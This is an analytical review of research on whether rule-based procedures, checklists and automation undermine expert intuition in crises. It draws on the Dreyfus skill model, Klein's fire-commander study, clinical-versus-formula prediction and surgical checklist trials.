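# Rule-based automation and expert judgement in crises: do programmed rules displace intuition?

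## The argument and where it came from

Organisations that do dangerous work, such as air traffic control services, air forces and military headquarters, decide in advance what their people and machines should do when something goes wrong. Engineers build some of these instructions into software, and operators memorise others or read them off a checklist. These instructions are appealing because a frightened person with seconds to act can carry out a remembered step more easily than invent one. Critics object that people who spend their careers following instructions get good at that but never become experts, and so fail in emergencies the instructions don't cover. An influential version of this criticism comes from two brothers at the University of California, Berkeley, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the operations researcher Stuart Dreyfus, who studied pilots in emergencies for the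 US Air Force in the late 1970s.

*The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models of Aircraft Pilot* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979) describes an imagined case close to the choice an operator can face. A pilot's aircraft stops responding to the controls as expected, and nothing in the pilot's experience resembles what is happening. The pilot reads the instruments, reasons from principles learned in training and concludes that a critical control device has failed. Instructors have told the pilot to eject in that case. If the diagnosis is right, the instruction may well save the pilot's life. But suppose, going beyond the paper's example, that the device still half works and that a pilot who had met the same trouble before could bring the aircraft home. This pilot has to follow the programmed response or depart from it without knowing whether the device has failed completely or still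 half works.

The instruction to eject is a rule because it links a described condition to a response, and a person or a machine can follow it without judging the whole situation. A procedure is an ordered set of rules for one task or emergency, such as a checklist for an engine fire. A complete failure of the control device is a contingency, an event that designers foresaw and wrote a response for. A novel situation is one that no written rule fits, or where the rule that seems to fit gives a bad result, as it would for the pilot with the half-working device. A crisis is any situation with high stakes, little time and uncertain information. Many crises are contingencies, such as an engine fire on take-off, for which every pilot has a procedure.

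### The quarrel over Boldface

The Air Force's standard preparation for emergencies was called Boldface. Pilots memorised a set of emergency steps and took a test on them every few months. Jack Thorpe, a lieutenant with a doctorate in psychology, thought this was crazy. He wanted to put pilots through simulated emergencies and let them find out whether their responses worked. Hubert Dreyfus told the story in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, an interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996). Thorpe had read *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus's 1972 attack on rule-based artificial intelligence, and hoped that a well-known professor's agreement would help him persuade his superiors. He offered Dreyfus research money. Dreyfus turned it down because he knew nothing about pilots, but his brother Stuart talked him into it. The brothers decided to think about cars and drivers,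 then change these to planes and pilots when they handed the work over.

That history affects how much the 1979 report can prove, because one side in a dispute about training asked for it, and the brothers had their theory of skill before they applied it to pilots. They did look at Air Force research, and one result fit their theory well. Joseph De Maio and colleagues had compared how student pilots and instructor pilots detect abnormal instrument readings. The instructors were faster and more accurate. The students scanned the instruments in a systematic order, while the instructors showed no pattern that the researchers could detect. Dreyfus later told Shields and colleagues that the instructors had unknowingly abandoned the scanning rule they were teaching. The finding is good evidence that experienced pilots do not use the beginner's rule, but weaker evidence that they use no rule at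 all, because they may have followed a pattern the researchers could not detect.

### Three models of a pilot in an emergency

Dreyfus and Dreyfus set out three accounts of what goes on when a pilot handles an emergency. They called the rule-based account "nonsituational", because every step in it can happen without any grasp of the situation as a whole. It has four parts:

1. A list of features, meaning cues that anyone can recognise out of context. Altitude, runway length and the engine-fire light are examples.
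2. A grid of descriptive categories for each feature. Runway length might be short, medium or long; altitude might go to the nearest ten feet below 100 feet and to the nearest thousand above 2,000.
3. A selection rule that assigns the category from a measurement. A runway under 4,000 feet might count as short.
4. A state-to-response rule. The categories of all the relevant features together make up the "state", and the rule gives a sequence of movements for each state. For "altitude 200 feet, runway short, position immediately above beginning of runway", the response might include pulling back on the yoke and advancing the throttle, which are the movements of a pilot who breaks off a landing to go around again.

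A digital computer could run all of this. The difficulty is that the number of states multiplies with each added feature. Ten features with three categories each give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations, and the last rule has to assign a response to every one.

In the rival "situational" model, the pilot remembers many typical situations, which the brothers called paradigms. The pilot sees the present moment as similar to one of them, notices when the likeness breaks down, and shifts to another that experience has linked to that kind of breakdown. Each paradigm comes with an action. On a landing in a strong crosswind, the pilot sees that the aircraft can no longer straighten up and stay within the landing path, and goes around. The pilot does not use a list of features to judge similarity. A paradigm also need not copy any one past event. After an hour in a simulator on landings that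 touch down too far along the runway, a trainee should come away with a picture of the typical late touchdown, which may match none of the runs. The brothers relied here on the work of the psychologist Michael Posner, who had shown people a series of distorted versions of a figure and found that they later picked out the undistorted original as the best example, even if they had never seen it.

The brothers thought that most pilots in most emergencies fall somewhere in between, and they wrote an "intermediate" model for them. In this model, the pilot recognises the kind of situation at once, but the pilot's paradigms are too few and too coarse to supply an action as well. So the pilot picks out the features that stand out (high in the approach, poor visibility) and applies a maxim, a remembered guideline for what to do given those features. Unlike the rules of the nonsituational model, which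 use features that need only a measurement, such as "runway under 4,000 feet", maxims use features such as "high in the approach", which make sense only to somebody who has flown approaches.

The report also contains a good deal of speculation about the brain that readers need not accept. The brothers linked rules to the left hemisphere and recognition to the right, and they suggested that the brain might match situations as an optical hologram picks out a familiar shape, by comparing whole patterns of light rather than lists of features. They wanted to answer psychologists who asked how anyone could recognise anything without unconscious rules. Hubert Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called the hologram idea vague and implausible and admitted that nobody had found such a mechanism in the brain. By then he had a better answer in artificial neural networks, which learn from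 examples how to respond without anyone writing the rules.

### Predictions, and a concession

From each model the brothers derived a training programme for pilots who could already fly well in normal conditions.

| Model behind the training | What the pilot learns | Predicted result | Predicted drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsituational | Facts that define each class of emergency, and how to check for them one after another | "At best, advanced novice behavior" | Finer distinctions take more time to check |
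| Intermediate | Vivid examples of each type of emergency, with maxims for choosing the action | Moderately skilled response | Recalling the right maxim takes time, and maxims fade from memory |
| Situational | Many more, narrower examples, each with a single plan of recovery | Highly skilled response | None given; this skill should fade least |

They had another reason to expect little from the nonsituational programme. They argued that instructors themselves recognise emergencies by similarity, so the defining facts an instructor writes down for students can only approximate what the instructor responds to.

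Dreyfus and Dreyfus ran no trial of the three programmes, so all of these levels are predictions deduced from the models they were defending. They thought that a pilot who listened to one of Thorpe's simulated emergencies with detachment would take in a string of facts, while one who felt involved would form a paradigm. They advised instructors to say "You are" and never "The plane is". To test the idea, they proposed that researchers measure stress during training and see whether the more involved pilots later did better. Two years later, Stuart Dreyfus (1981), in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, reported that the Air Force had adopted Thorpe's method in place of Boldface for pilots of the new F-15 fighter. This shows that Thorpe's side had won an argument inside the Air Force, but not that the pilots got better at surviving emergencies.

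The brothers were milder about Boldface itself than the story of the quarrel suggests. They observed in a footnote that its emergencies were always obvious failures of a specific system, so pilots got no practice in working out what was wrong. The "advanced novice" verdict therefore applies to a more ambitious rule-based course than the one the Air Force was running. The brothers also said that Boldface seemed right for beginners and should raise their survival rate. In the same footnote they proposed improving it with a better set of rules, "branching policies", in which the next action depends on what has happened so far.

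### From pilots to a general warning

The claim that rules might do harm, rather than just fall short, came the following year. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) described five stages between following rules and recognizing immediately what to do. They warned designers of training aids that an intricate aid might improve learners' performance at their current stage but hold them back from the next, or even encourage a return to an earlier one. They gave no experiment or case to support this warning. Their method was descriptive and drew on accounts of learning chess, languages and jazz, interviews with pilots, and instruction manuals. Stuart Dreyfus openly acknowledged this a year later, asking readers to test his account against their own experience and accept his conclusions only if the account matched it.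 In the same report, he accepted formal models for routine operational decisions because they free experts to work on more important problems.

During the 1980s the brothers' main target was the expert system, a program built from rules that specialists had stated in interviews. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) argued in *Mindless Machines* that experts asked to state rules go back to the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use, so the resulting program can beat beginners but never the experts it came from. They cited a comparison on nineteen hospital patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program Internist-I missed eighteen of the diagnoses, a team of hospital clinicians missed fifteen and a committee of medical experts missed eight. This order matches the brothers' prediction, but the sample was too small, and the gap between the program and the hospital clinicians too narrow, to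 show that such programs will never beat experts.

*Mind over Machine* (1986) brought this work together and made the five stages widely known. The book gives deliberation a larger role in expertise than some readers have supposed. In reply to one critic, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) pointed to its section on experts who are unsure what to do and stop to deliberate.

The strongest warning is in a later essay, *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, written about 1997. In it, Dreyfus and Dreyfus used "calculative rationality" for the reasoning of novices and competent performers, who apply rules to separate facts. They wrote that public decisions understandably favour this reasoning because people want to see the grounds and argue about them. A ballistics expert who has looked at thousands of bullets and simply knows that this one came from that gun will not persuade a jury, so the court hears from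 somebody who can point to marks and cite principles. If this is repeated across a bureaucratic society, they warned, "skill and expertise will be lost". The essay's examples are courts, psychiatric hearings and medicine. Air traffic controllers and military commanders do not have to persuade a jury, and they work under time pressure with far more automation, so applying the warning to them requires evidence from their own work.

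Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, apply this line of thought to generative AI, which lets novices produce work that once took years of apprenticeship. They fear that the technology will also remove the junior jobs in which people acquire the judgement to supervise it.

### The argument in steps

Put together and aimed at dangerous work, the argument runs as follows:

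1. Expertise consists in recognising situations, and not in following rules.
2. No set of rules covers every situation that can arise.
3. Working under rules prevents people from gaining expertise, erodes the expertise they have, or overrides it.
4. When a crisis arises that the rules do not cover, a person has to act, and needs expertise to act well.
5. So systems that try to encode a response to everything leave competent operators in place where experts are needed.

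The third step contains three claims. A newcomer who only ever follows prompts may never learn to recognise situations; a veteran's skill may fade, which is the worry in Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*; and an expert whose skill is intact may still defer to the machine. Each could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy. The Dreyfus brothers themselves limited the first claim. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), they held that the rules a beginner learns shape all later experience and play an important part in how good the person finally becomes. On that view, rules do no harm as a starting point, but they become a problem when the work never lets people move beyond them.

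The claim that experts recognise situations is also in tension with the claim that a crisis the rules do not cover needs an expert, because recognition draws on past cases. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded that in a situation unlike anything the expert has met, the expert reasons from a theory of the domain, much as a beginner does. The pilot in their ejection case does this. No paradigm fits, so the pilot works out the fault from principles and falls back on a rule. The argument therefore needs situations that the rule book does not cover but that are familiar enough for the expert to recognise. Such situations surely exist, because nobody can write down everything that a controller sees in twenty years. The case for intuition depends heavily on how common they are among real crises, which is an empirical question.

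Even if every step of the argument holds, an organisation should not necessarily have fewer rules. Suppose the rules cover a share *p* of crises. In those crises, following them strictly raises the chance of a good outcome by *g* compared with leaving matters to experts, and in the rest it lowers that chance by *h*. If all crises matter equally, strict rule-following gives better results overall whenever *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*. With invented figures, if rules cover 95 per cent of crises and add five percentage points in each, experts would need a 95-point advantage in the other 5 per cent to do equally well overall. The comparison changes greatly if the uncovered crisis kills hundreds of people, or if operators can keep both the rules and the skill to depart from them.

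## Competence, expertise and intuition

The argument begins with the claim that expertise consists in recognising situations, not following rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus defended it by describing how adults learn a skill in five stages, from novice to expert. Their favourite example was a driver, who in their account of the later stages is taking a curved motorway exit ramp a little too fast.

### The five stages

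An instructor gives a novice driver rules based on things anyone can identify without knowing how to drive, such as the number on the speedometer. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) gives the example of shifting into second gear when the needle reaches ten. The novice acts on the rule alone, which fails when it leaves out something that matters. If the driver shifts too soon on a hill or with a heavy load, the car stalls. Even a novice brings some skill to the lesson. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) point out that nobody gives learners a rule for working out that the things they see in a mirror are behind them.

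An advanced beginner at driving also notices things that people learn only from experience, such as the sound of a straining engine or the tilted head of another driver who is looking at a phone. The learner can now use maxims that mention these things, such as shifting down when the engine strains, but no description of the sound can replace hearing it a few times. The learner still works out each action from rules and maxims, which gets harder as they multiply, because the learner can't yet tell which ones matter at the moment.

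The competent driver copes with this overload by choosing a plan. A driver who has decided to get across town quickly attends to lanes and traffic lights and ignores the scenery. On the exit ramp, this driver considers the speed, the road surface and the urgency of the trip, concludes that the car is going too fast, and decides whether to ease off the accelerator, release it or brake. Once drivers have a plan, they still follow rules for much of what they do. But nobody can list in advance every situation that might require a plan, so drivers have to choose one themselves without knowing whether it will work. They are relieved if the car gets round the curve and shaken if it starts to skid.

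The proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast, but goes back to rules to decide what to do, weighing how wet the road is and how close the car behind has come. Dreyfus says the right reaction takes longer to learn because there are far more ways of reacting to a situation than of seeing it. The expert driver reacts as soon as the feeling comes, lifting off the accelerator and braking by the right amount without comparing alternatives.

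The complaint that automation turns people into competent rule-followers doesn't quite fit the Dreyfus model of skill. In that model, competent performers choose their own plan and feel responsible for it. Operators whose system supplies both the plan and the steps never make that choice, so by the model's definitions they would remain advanced beginners.

The boundaries between the numbered stages are also less firm than they look. When Dreyfus and Dreyfus first published the model in 1980, "competence" was the second stage and covered roughly what they later called the advanced beginner. The fifth stage was "mastery", which meant moments of complete absorption in the work. Rousse and Dreyfus treat such absorption as a passing state and use "mastery" for a sixth stage, in which experts experiment with new ways of doing things. Dreyfus and Dreyfus gave no test for which stage a pilot or controller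 has reached, so claims that an organisation has left its people stuck at one stage are hard to check.

### Why more rules can halt progress

The step from competent to proficient matters most for dangerous work, because the brothers thought that learners who cling to rules get stuck there. Before they reach competence, drivers can blame a bad result on inadequate rules, but competent drivers choose the plan themselves and don't have that excuse. Dreyfus thought that they learn through the resulting elation and remorse. Good outcomes strengthen the way of seeing the situation that led to them, and bad outcomes weaken it, until an ability to tell situations apart gradually replaces the rules. For this to happen, learners have to take responsibility for their choices and even brood over them, rather than merely feel enthusiastic or fear looking foolish.

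In their essay on Socrates and expert systems, Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrated the danger of retreating into rules. A competent driver in a hurry overtakes dangerously, and only the other driver's quick action prevents an accident. The frightened driver may then adopt a new rule, such as never rushing, or overtaking only when it is exceedingly safe. The brothers thought this driver would stay timid and never get past competence. They thought a driver who feels the fright fully but doesn't ask what went wrong had a better chance of becoming an expert. One possible explanation is that a blanket rule against rushing also keeps the driver out of situations in which hurrying would be fine, so the driver never learns to tell them from the dangerous ones.

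The evidence for this is thin. Dreyfus cites the nursing researcher Patricia Benner, who studied student nurses at each stage and found that those who did not stay emotionally involved stopped developing and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules and features of modern medicine. That fits the theory, but nurses may also become detached because they are already struggling. The advice not to analyse mistakes is harder to accept. After a near miss, an airline needs to know what went wrong so that its other pilots can avoid it, and they can't learn that from one pilot's fright. Pilots can presumably feel responsible for a mistake and still help to analyse it, and the brothers gave no evidence that the analysis would stop them from learning.

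Rousse and Dreyfus add that learners can be comfortable stopping at competence. It is good enough for many jobs, and people who have chosen a plan can rely on procedures. They also tend to stick to the plan even when a different one would work better. To progress further, they have to risk abandoning the rules and trusting their intuition. Few organisations would let a learner take that risk with passengers on board, but they could allow it in a simulator.

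### Intuition and deliberation

Experts in the Dreyfus model do stop and think. The Dreyfus brothers called this "deliberative rationality", to distinguish it from the "calculative rationality" of people who apply rules to separate facts. On a wet exit ramp, a calculating driver applies rules about speed and road conditions, while a deliberating expert already sees the ramp as dangerous and asks whether that view is right. The main purpose of deliberating is to avoid tunnel vision. People tend to interpret each event in light of how they read the one before, and after several events they may have a badly mistaken picture of the whole. Experts try to guard against this by deliberately looking for another view of the situation, or by asking colleagues who may see it differently.

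Rousse and Dreyfus find a likely example in the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in August 1949. A team of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in to wildfires, saw the fire turn towards them, 200 yards away with flames 30 feet high. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, led them uphill through tall grass, but the fire kept gaining. Dodge then set fire to the grass around them and told the crew to lie down where it had burned. They thought he had gone mad. Dodge lay down in the ashes and survived, but thirteen of his men died. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that Dodge had vaguely registered the grass as more than an obstacle, and that when he lost confidence in reaching the ridge, he turned his attention to the grass and saw a way out.

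This is a reconstruction of one man's thoughts, based on an article that relied on a book about the fire. If it is right, Dodge's intuition about how to escape came from questioning his first intuition, to run. The deaths also show a weakness in a team's reliance on an expert's insight. The crew could not see what Dodge saw, and no drill had prepared them to understand his order.

### How fire commanders decide

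The psychologist Gary Klein looked for expert intuition in real emergencies. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to build a timeline. Wherever the officer could have acted differently, they asked what options the officer had considered and how the officer had chosen.

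The interviews produced 156 of these decision points. The researchers had expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options, and they thought this was a radical hypothesis. In fact they found commanders comparing options at only 18 points, or just under 12 per cent. At 127 points, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. At the other 11, the commander had to invent a response. From these results, Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model, which works as follows:

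1. The commander takes in cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises a familiar type of fire.
2. With the recognition come expectations about what will happen next and a short queue of possible actions, with the most typical one first.
3. If there is no time to spare, the commander orders the first action. Otherwise the commander imagines carrying it out in this particular place.
4. If the action works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it almost works, the commander modifies it, and if it fails, the commander moves on to the next action in the queue.
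5. If events don't match the expectations, the commander reconsiders what type of fire it is.

One commander went through these steps in less than a minute while rescuing a woman who had jumped off a highway overpass and was hanging semi-conscious on the metal supports of a sign. The commander considered one device at a time, without comparing any two. The first was the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and the woman was lying face down, so turning her over would have endangered her and the crew. A standard strap had the same problem. The commander then remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind, and ordered one.

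The belt turned out to be a poor choice. It was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better. Firefighters no longer thought of ropes as a main rescue tool, so the commander had not considered one. Recognition had quickly produced an option that seemed workable, but listing all the equipment on the truck might have produced a better one, if there had been time.

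Another officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. The officer did not understand why but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought the officer had noticed that the heat, noise and effect of the water did not fit the usual pattern.

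The study is good evidence of how experienced commanders remember making decisions, but weaker evidence of how they actually made them. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that made a moment count as a decision point, and they had no formal check that different people would classify the same point the same way. Klein and colleagues said they were not presenting their data as firm evidence for the model. They also studied how commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly, so the 127 cases of recognition cannot show that intuition works better than a checklist. Klein and Daniel Kahneman later worked out when such intuitions deserve trust.

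The study also does not show that experts do without rules. Klein and colleagues attributed none of the 156 decisions to a "procedural rule", but they were looking for rules so free of context that a complete novice could safely follow them. They also described the commanders as following an "if x, then y" strategy, in which the hard part is knowing that x is true. A novice can quickly learn to leave a roof that is about to collapse, but an expert can recognise such a roof from its spongy feel underfoot. The evidence fits a more modest claim better than it fits the brothers' claim. Experts may use rules, but they often need experience to know when a rule applies. This need for experience limits written rules less where an instrument can detect the condition, as an engine-fire light does.

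### Evidence from chess and the cockpit

In the brothers' own demonstration, Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own over a series of games. The adding should have left him almost no attention for working out moves, so it is hard to see how he could have played so well without recognising good ones. But the demonstration involved only one player, and the brothers' accounts do not give the number of games or the scores, or mention any games without the adding for comparison. The result suggests that recognition alone can produce strong chess, but Kaplan might still have played better with time to think.

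The study of pilots that the Dreyfus brothers cited was a proper experiment, but its result is less clear than they implied. In *Visual Scanning*, De Maio, Parkinson, Leshowitz and colleagues (1976) showed twelve student pilots and twelve instructors slides of an instrument panel for two seconds each. The pilots pressed a lever to report whether any instrument showed a wrong reading. One of the researchers was Jack Thorpe, the officer who later brought in Hubert Dreyfus.

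The researchers used reaction times, not eye tracking, to infer the order in which pilots scanned their instruments. If a pilot always reads the instruments in the same order, errors on the later ones should take longer to find, and the ranking from fastest to slowest should be the same for small errors as for large ones. Only four of the twelve students and none of the instructors met this test. The test was very strict, since it required a perfect match between the two rankings, and some instructors came close.

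The researchers suggested explanations under which the instructors could still have been following rules. The instructors might have rechecked instruments, as they would in flight. They might also have changed the order in which they checked them during the session, so that averaging across slides hid a pattern they followed on any one slide. Even so, the instructors did better than the students without following a detectable fixed order, which is evidence against the idea that expertise is the beginner's routine done faster.

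### Are the rules only hidden?

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, thought that experts follow rules they are no longer aware of. When we learn to tie our shoes, we think hard about each step, and after years of practice we do it without attention. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1979) gave several arguments against this kind of view in *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models*. If the rules had merely become unconscious, they argued, it would be hard to explain why performance improves so dramatically and changes so much in style. It would also be odd that skilled people do worse than beginners when they attend to the elementary steps. Touch typists, for example, can't remember which finger types "b" when they try.

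Feigenbaum himself reported that when he suggested to experts the rules they seemed to be using, they would agree, but then add that anyone who has seen enough patients or rocks knows the rule isn't true.

These observations count against the idea that experts still use the rules they learned as beginners, but they do not exclude more complicated rules that nobody has ever been aware of. In 1980 the Dreyfus brothers admitted that they could not prove in principle that the brain does not store abstract rules, though they said that no experiment supported the idea that it does. Gobet and Chassy (2009) propose in *Expertise and Intuition* that experts recognise large patterns that they have built up in memory from smaller ones. This would explain why an expert seems to grasp a whole situation at once, and would make that ability less mysterious than it is in the Dreyfus account.

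The dispute matters less than it seems to for people who write procedures. If experts follow rules that nobody can state, those rules can't be put in a checklist. Written rules would therefore leave out part of what experts know even if Feigenbaum were right about the brain.

A related worry is that much of the case rests on people's accounts of their own experience. The brothers defended this by pointing out that laboratory experiments can also mislead, citing Konecni and Ebbesen's research on judges who set bail and pass sentence. In the laboratory the judges followed the published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. This is a good reason to study experts at work, but little reason to trust their descriptions of themselves, because the researchers learned what the judges did by watching them. Similarly, the fire officer's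 explanation that he had a "sixth sense" left out the cues that probably mattered.

### The dispute with Gobet

The psychologist Fernand Gobet objected that the Dreyfus brothers' model leaves out much of what experts do. In *The Future of Expertise* (2018), he accused them of ignoring a large body of evidence, which Adriaan de Groot began to collect in the 1940s, that strong chess players search through possible moves and replies before they choose. He called the theory "at variance with empirical data and indeed common sense".

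Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, replied that Gobet had missed the condition "when things are proceeding normally" in the Dreyfus brothers' claim that experts don't solve problems or make decisions. The brothers had discussed other situations elsewhere. Stuart Dreyfus had written approvingly about de Groot's work. He argued that search is unusually useful in chess because a player can picture a future position completely and judge it as intuitively as the one on the board. He doubted that search was crucial even in chess, since strong masters still play at expert level with only ten seconds a move.

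Dreyfus and Rousse are right about what the brothers wrote, since even the 1979 report said that grandmasters consider around 200 sequences of moves. But Gobet is more convincing about how experts think. A master who plays well in ten seconds may play better in ten minutes, and if so, search contributes something. The condition that things are proceeding normally also needs a clear definition. If we call a situation abnormal whenever an expert stops to think about it, no observation of an expert thinking could count against the theory.

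In *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, Gobet argues that expertise depends on intuition and deliberate search together. Klein's commanders described something similar. Their first idea came from recognition, and when they had time, they tested it in their imagination before acting.

### The expert in a new situation

The Dreyfus brothers conceded that an expert who meets something truly unfamiliar has to reason. According to Rousse and Dreyfus, this happens when no view of the situation comes to mind, or when one does and events then undermine it. The expert is left with a collection of facts and falls back on rules and maxims. They say performance then generally gets worse, at least for a time.

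Intuition can be harmful when conditions differ from those in which it was learned. An expert American driver in England still reacts quickly and confidently, which can send the car towards oncoming traffic. Until new habits form, the driver is safer repeating the simple rule "keep left". An expert whose mind goes blank knows to stop and think, but a driver whose old reactions still feel right may not realise the need to.

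The fireground study includes a clear example of experts without relevant experience. An enormous oil tank at a rural pumping station ruptured in midwinter and caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of them had seen anything like it. Klein and colleagues wrote that the chiefs "were reduced to the level of novices". The chiefs spent two days trying to work out what to do and took the third day off just to plan. At this fire, commanders relied on recognition at 10 of the 22 decision points and compared options at 8. In all the other incidents combined, they relied on recognition at 117 of 134 decision points and compared options at 10. Some of that difference may be due to the slower pace and the group discussions, but the chiefs also said that their heads were "like stone".

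The chiefs finally brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of this size, and the consultants saw immediately what to do. An organisation can therefore prepare for some crises that are new to it by knowing whom to call, provided the crisis lasts long enough for them to help. This fire burned for a week, but a pilot or an air traffic controller will not have that much time.

A second experiment by De Maio and colleagues suggests that experts may learn an unfamiliar task faster than others without starting any better. Nine instructor pilots, nine student pilots and nine university students had to find the numbers from 10 to 59 in order on a jumbled grid and report the colour of each. The instructors were no faster than the others on the first trial, but they improved steadily over eight trials. The other groups did not, apart from one student pilot who had started very slowly. The groups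 were small, and the task was nothing like an emergency.

When a crisis is new to the experts as well as to the rule-writers, an organisation cannot rely on the experts to see at once what to do. They may still be useful because, like the officer in the burning house, they may notice early that something is wrong. They may also recognise parts of the situation and adapt more quickly. But they will also have to reason from principles, and long experience of ordinary cases does not guarantee that they know those principles well. An organisation that expects its people to face new situations therefore has to teach them theory as well as give them practice.

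Crises that no rule covers but that resemble something the expert has handled before may well be common. Klein and colleagues deliberately collected about thirty difficult incidents, and only the one at the pumping station left experienced commanders with so little to guide them. But a fire commander may have been to hundreds of house fires, whereas an airline pilot can retire without ever having had an engine fail.

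## When a rule decides better than an expert

A pilot who has never lost an engine has no similar experience to draw on when one fails, but a checklist can pass on what other crews and the aircraft's engineers have learned. This is one reason to trust a rule over a person's intuition. Another comes from research on much calmer decisions, in which psychologists since the 1950s have compared how often experts and simple formulas make correct predictions.

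### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison between expert judgement and fixed rules famous with a short book in 1954. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the two methods. In the clinical method, a person thinks informally about the facts of a case, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the mechanical method, a fixed rule that a clerk could apply, such as an equation, turns the facts into a prediction.

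Meehl found about twenty studies that compared formulas with human judgement on questions such as how well students would do and whether patients would become violent. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the psychologists had.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of a much larger set of studies on human health and behaviour, and found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the formula was more accurate in 63 of the 136 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. The formulas did especially well at predicting university grades, throat infections, suicide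 attempts and how long psychiatric patients would stay in hospital.

Experts rarely beat formulas in these studies, but they did equally well in nearly half of them, so the research is less one-sided than the summary people often give, "formulas beat experts". A tie is a good reason to use the formula if experts are expensive, but a weaker one if an expert has to be present anyway. The studies also tested only how well people combine facts into a prediction, and people still had to decide which facts mattered and collect them.

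### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The tests came from 861 patients with known diagnoses, and each gave scores on 11 scales. Goldberg used the clinicians' answers to work out how much weight each of them gave to each scale, then built a formula from those weights to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

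The formulas used no information that the clinicians didn't have, but they always gave the same answer for the same scores. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice, because they are tired or still thinking about the previous case.

Some algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a clinician's judgements consist of what the imitating formula would say plus some departures from it. Let *r* be the correlation between the formula's answers and the truth, *R* the correlation between the formula and the clinician, and *d* the correlation between the departures and the truth. The clinician's own correlation with the truth is then

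*Rr* + √(1 − *R*²) × *d*.

If the departures are pure noise, *d* is zero and the clinician scores *Rr*, which is less than *r* whenever the clinician is at all inconsistent. With invented figures of 0.40 for *r* and 0.80 for *R*, the formula scores 0.40 and the clinician 0.32. To match the formula, the clinician would need departures that correlate at about 0.13 with the truth.

In the Dreyfus account of intuition, experts are valuable because they depart from the rule when the case calls for it. Goldberg's clinicians also departed from their own rules, but those departures added too little information to make up for the random error they introduced.

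Consistency can even make up for a bad formula. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, compared experts' hiring judgements with formulas that used random weights. As long as a formula applied the same weights to every applicant, it reliably did better than the experts, across three datasets with 847 people in total. This is probably because most things employers measure go with better job performance, so any formula that adds them up consistently will tend to give better applicants higher scores.

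Most of these predictions had little in common with decisions in a crisis, and many were about outcomes months or years away. Kahneman and Klein also point out that the clues were generally weak and noisy, so the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. They knew of no study in this tradition in which clinicians had missed a very strong clue that the formula used. The research therefore gives good reason to distrust an interviewer's hunch about a job applicant, but little reason to distrust a fire officer who feels the roof going soft.

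### Checklists in simulated emergencies

Better evidence about crises comes from hospitals. Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding during operations are fairly common in large hospitals, but an individual doctor or nurse may rarely see either. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), Alex Arriaga and colleagues tested whether written instructions would help. Seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals in the Boston area worked through 106 simulated crises, including severe allergic reactions and air bubbles in the bloodstream. Each team used checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory for the rest. Physicians watched recordings and scored the teams on 47 key steps. The teams missed 23 per cent of the steps when working from memory and 6 per cent when using the checklists, and every team did better with the checklists.

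In *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues (2024) explain that the checklists covered not only crises with an obvious cause but also dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen when nobody knew the reason. So people who write rules can prepare for some crises without knowing what will cause them, by writing down what to check and how to keep the patient alive in the meantime.

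The trial had important limits. The researchers took the 47 steps from published guidelines, so the scores measure how closely teams followed accepted practice, not how many patients would have lived. An expert who skipped a step for a good reason would have lost a mark. Gawande and colleagues also saw some participants start using a checklist and then put it down mid-crisis. Others asked who should read it aloud, and whether to use it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team had run out of ideas.

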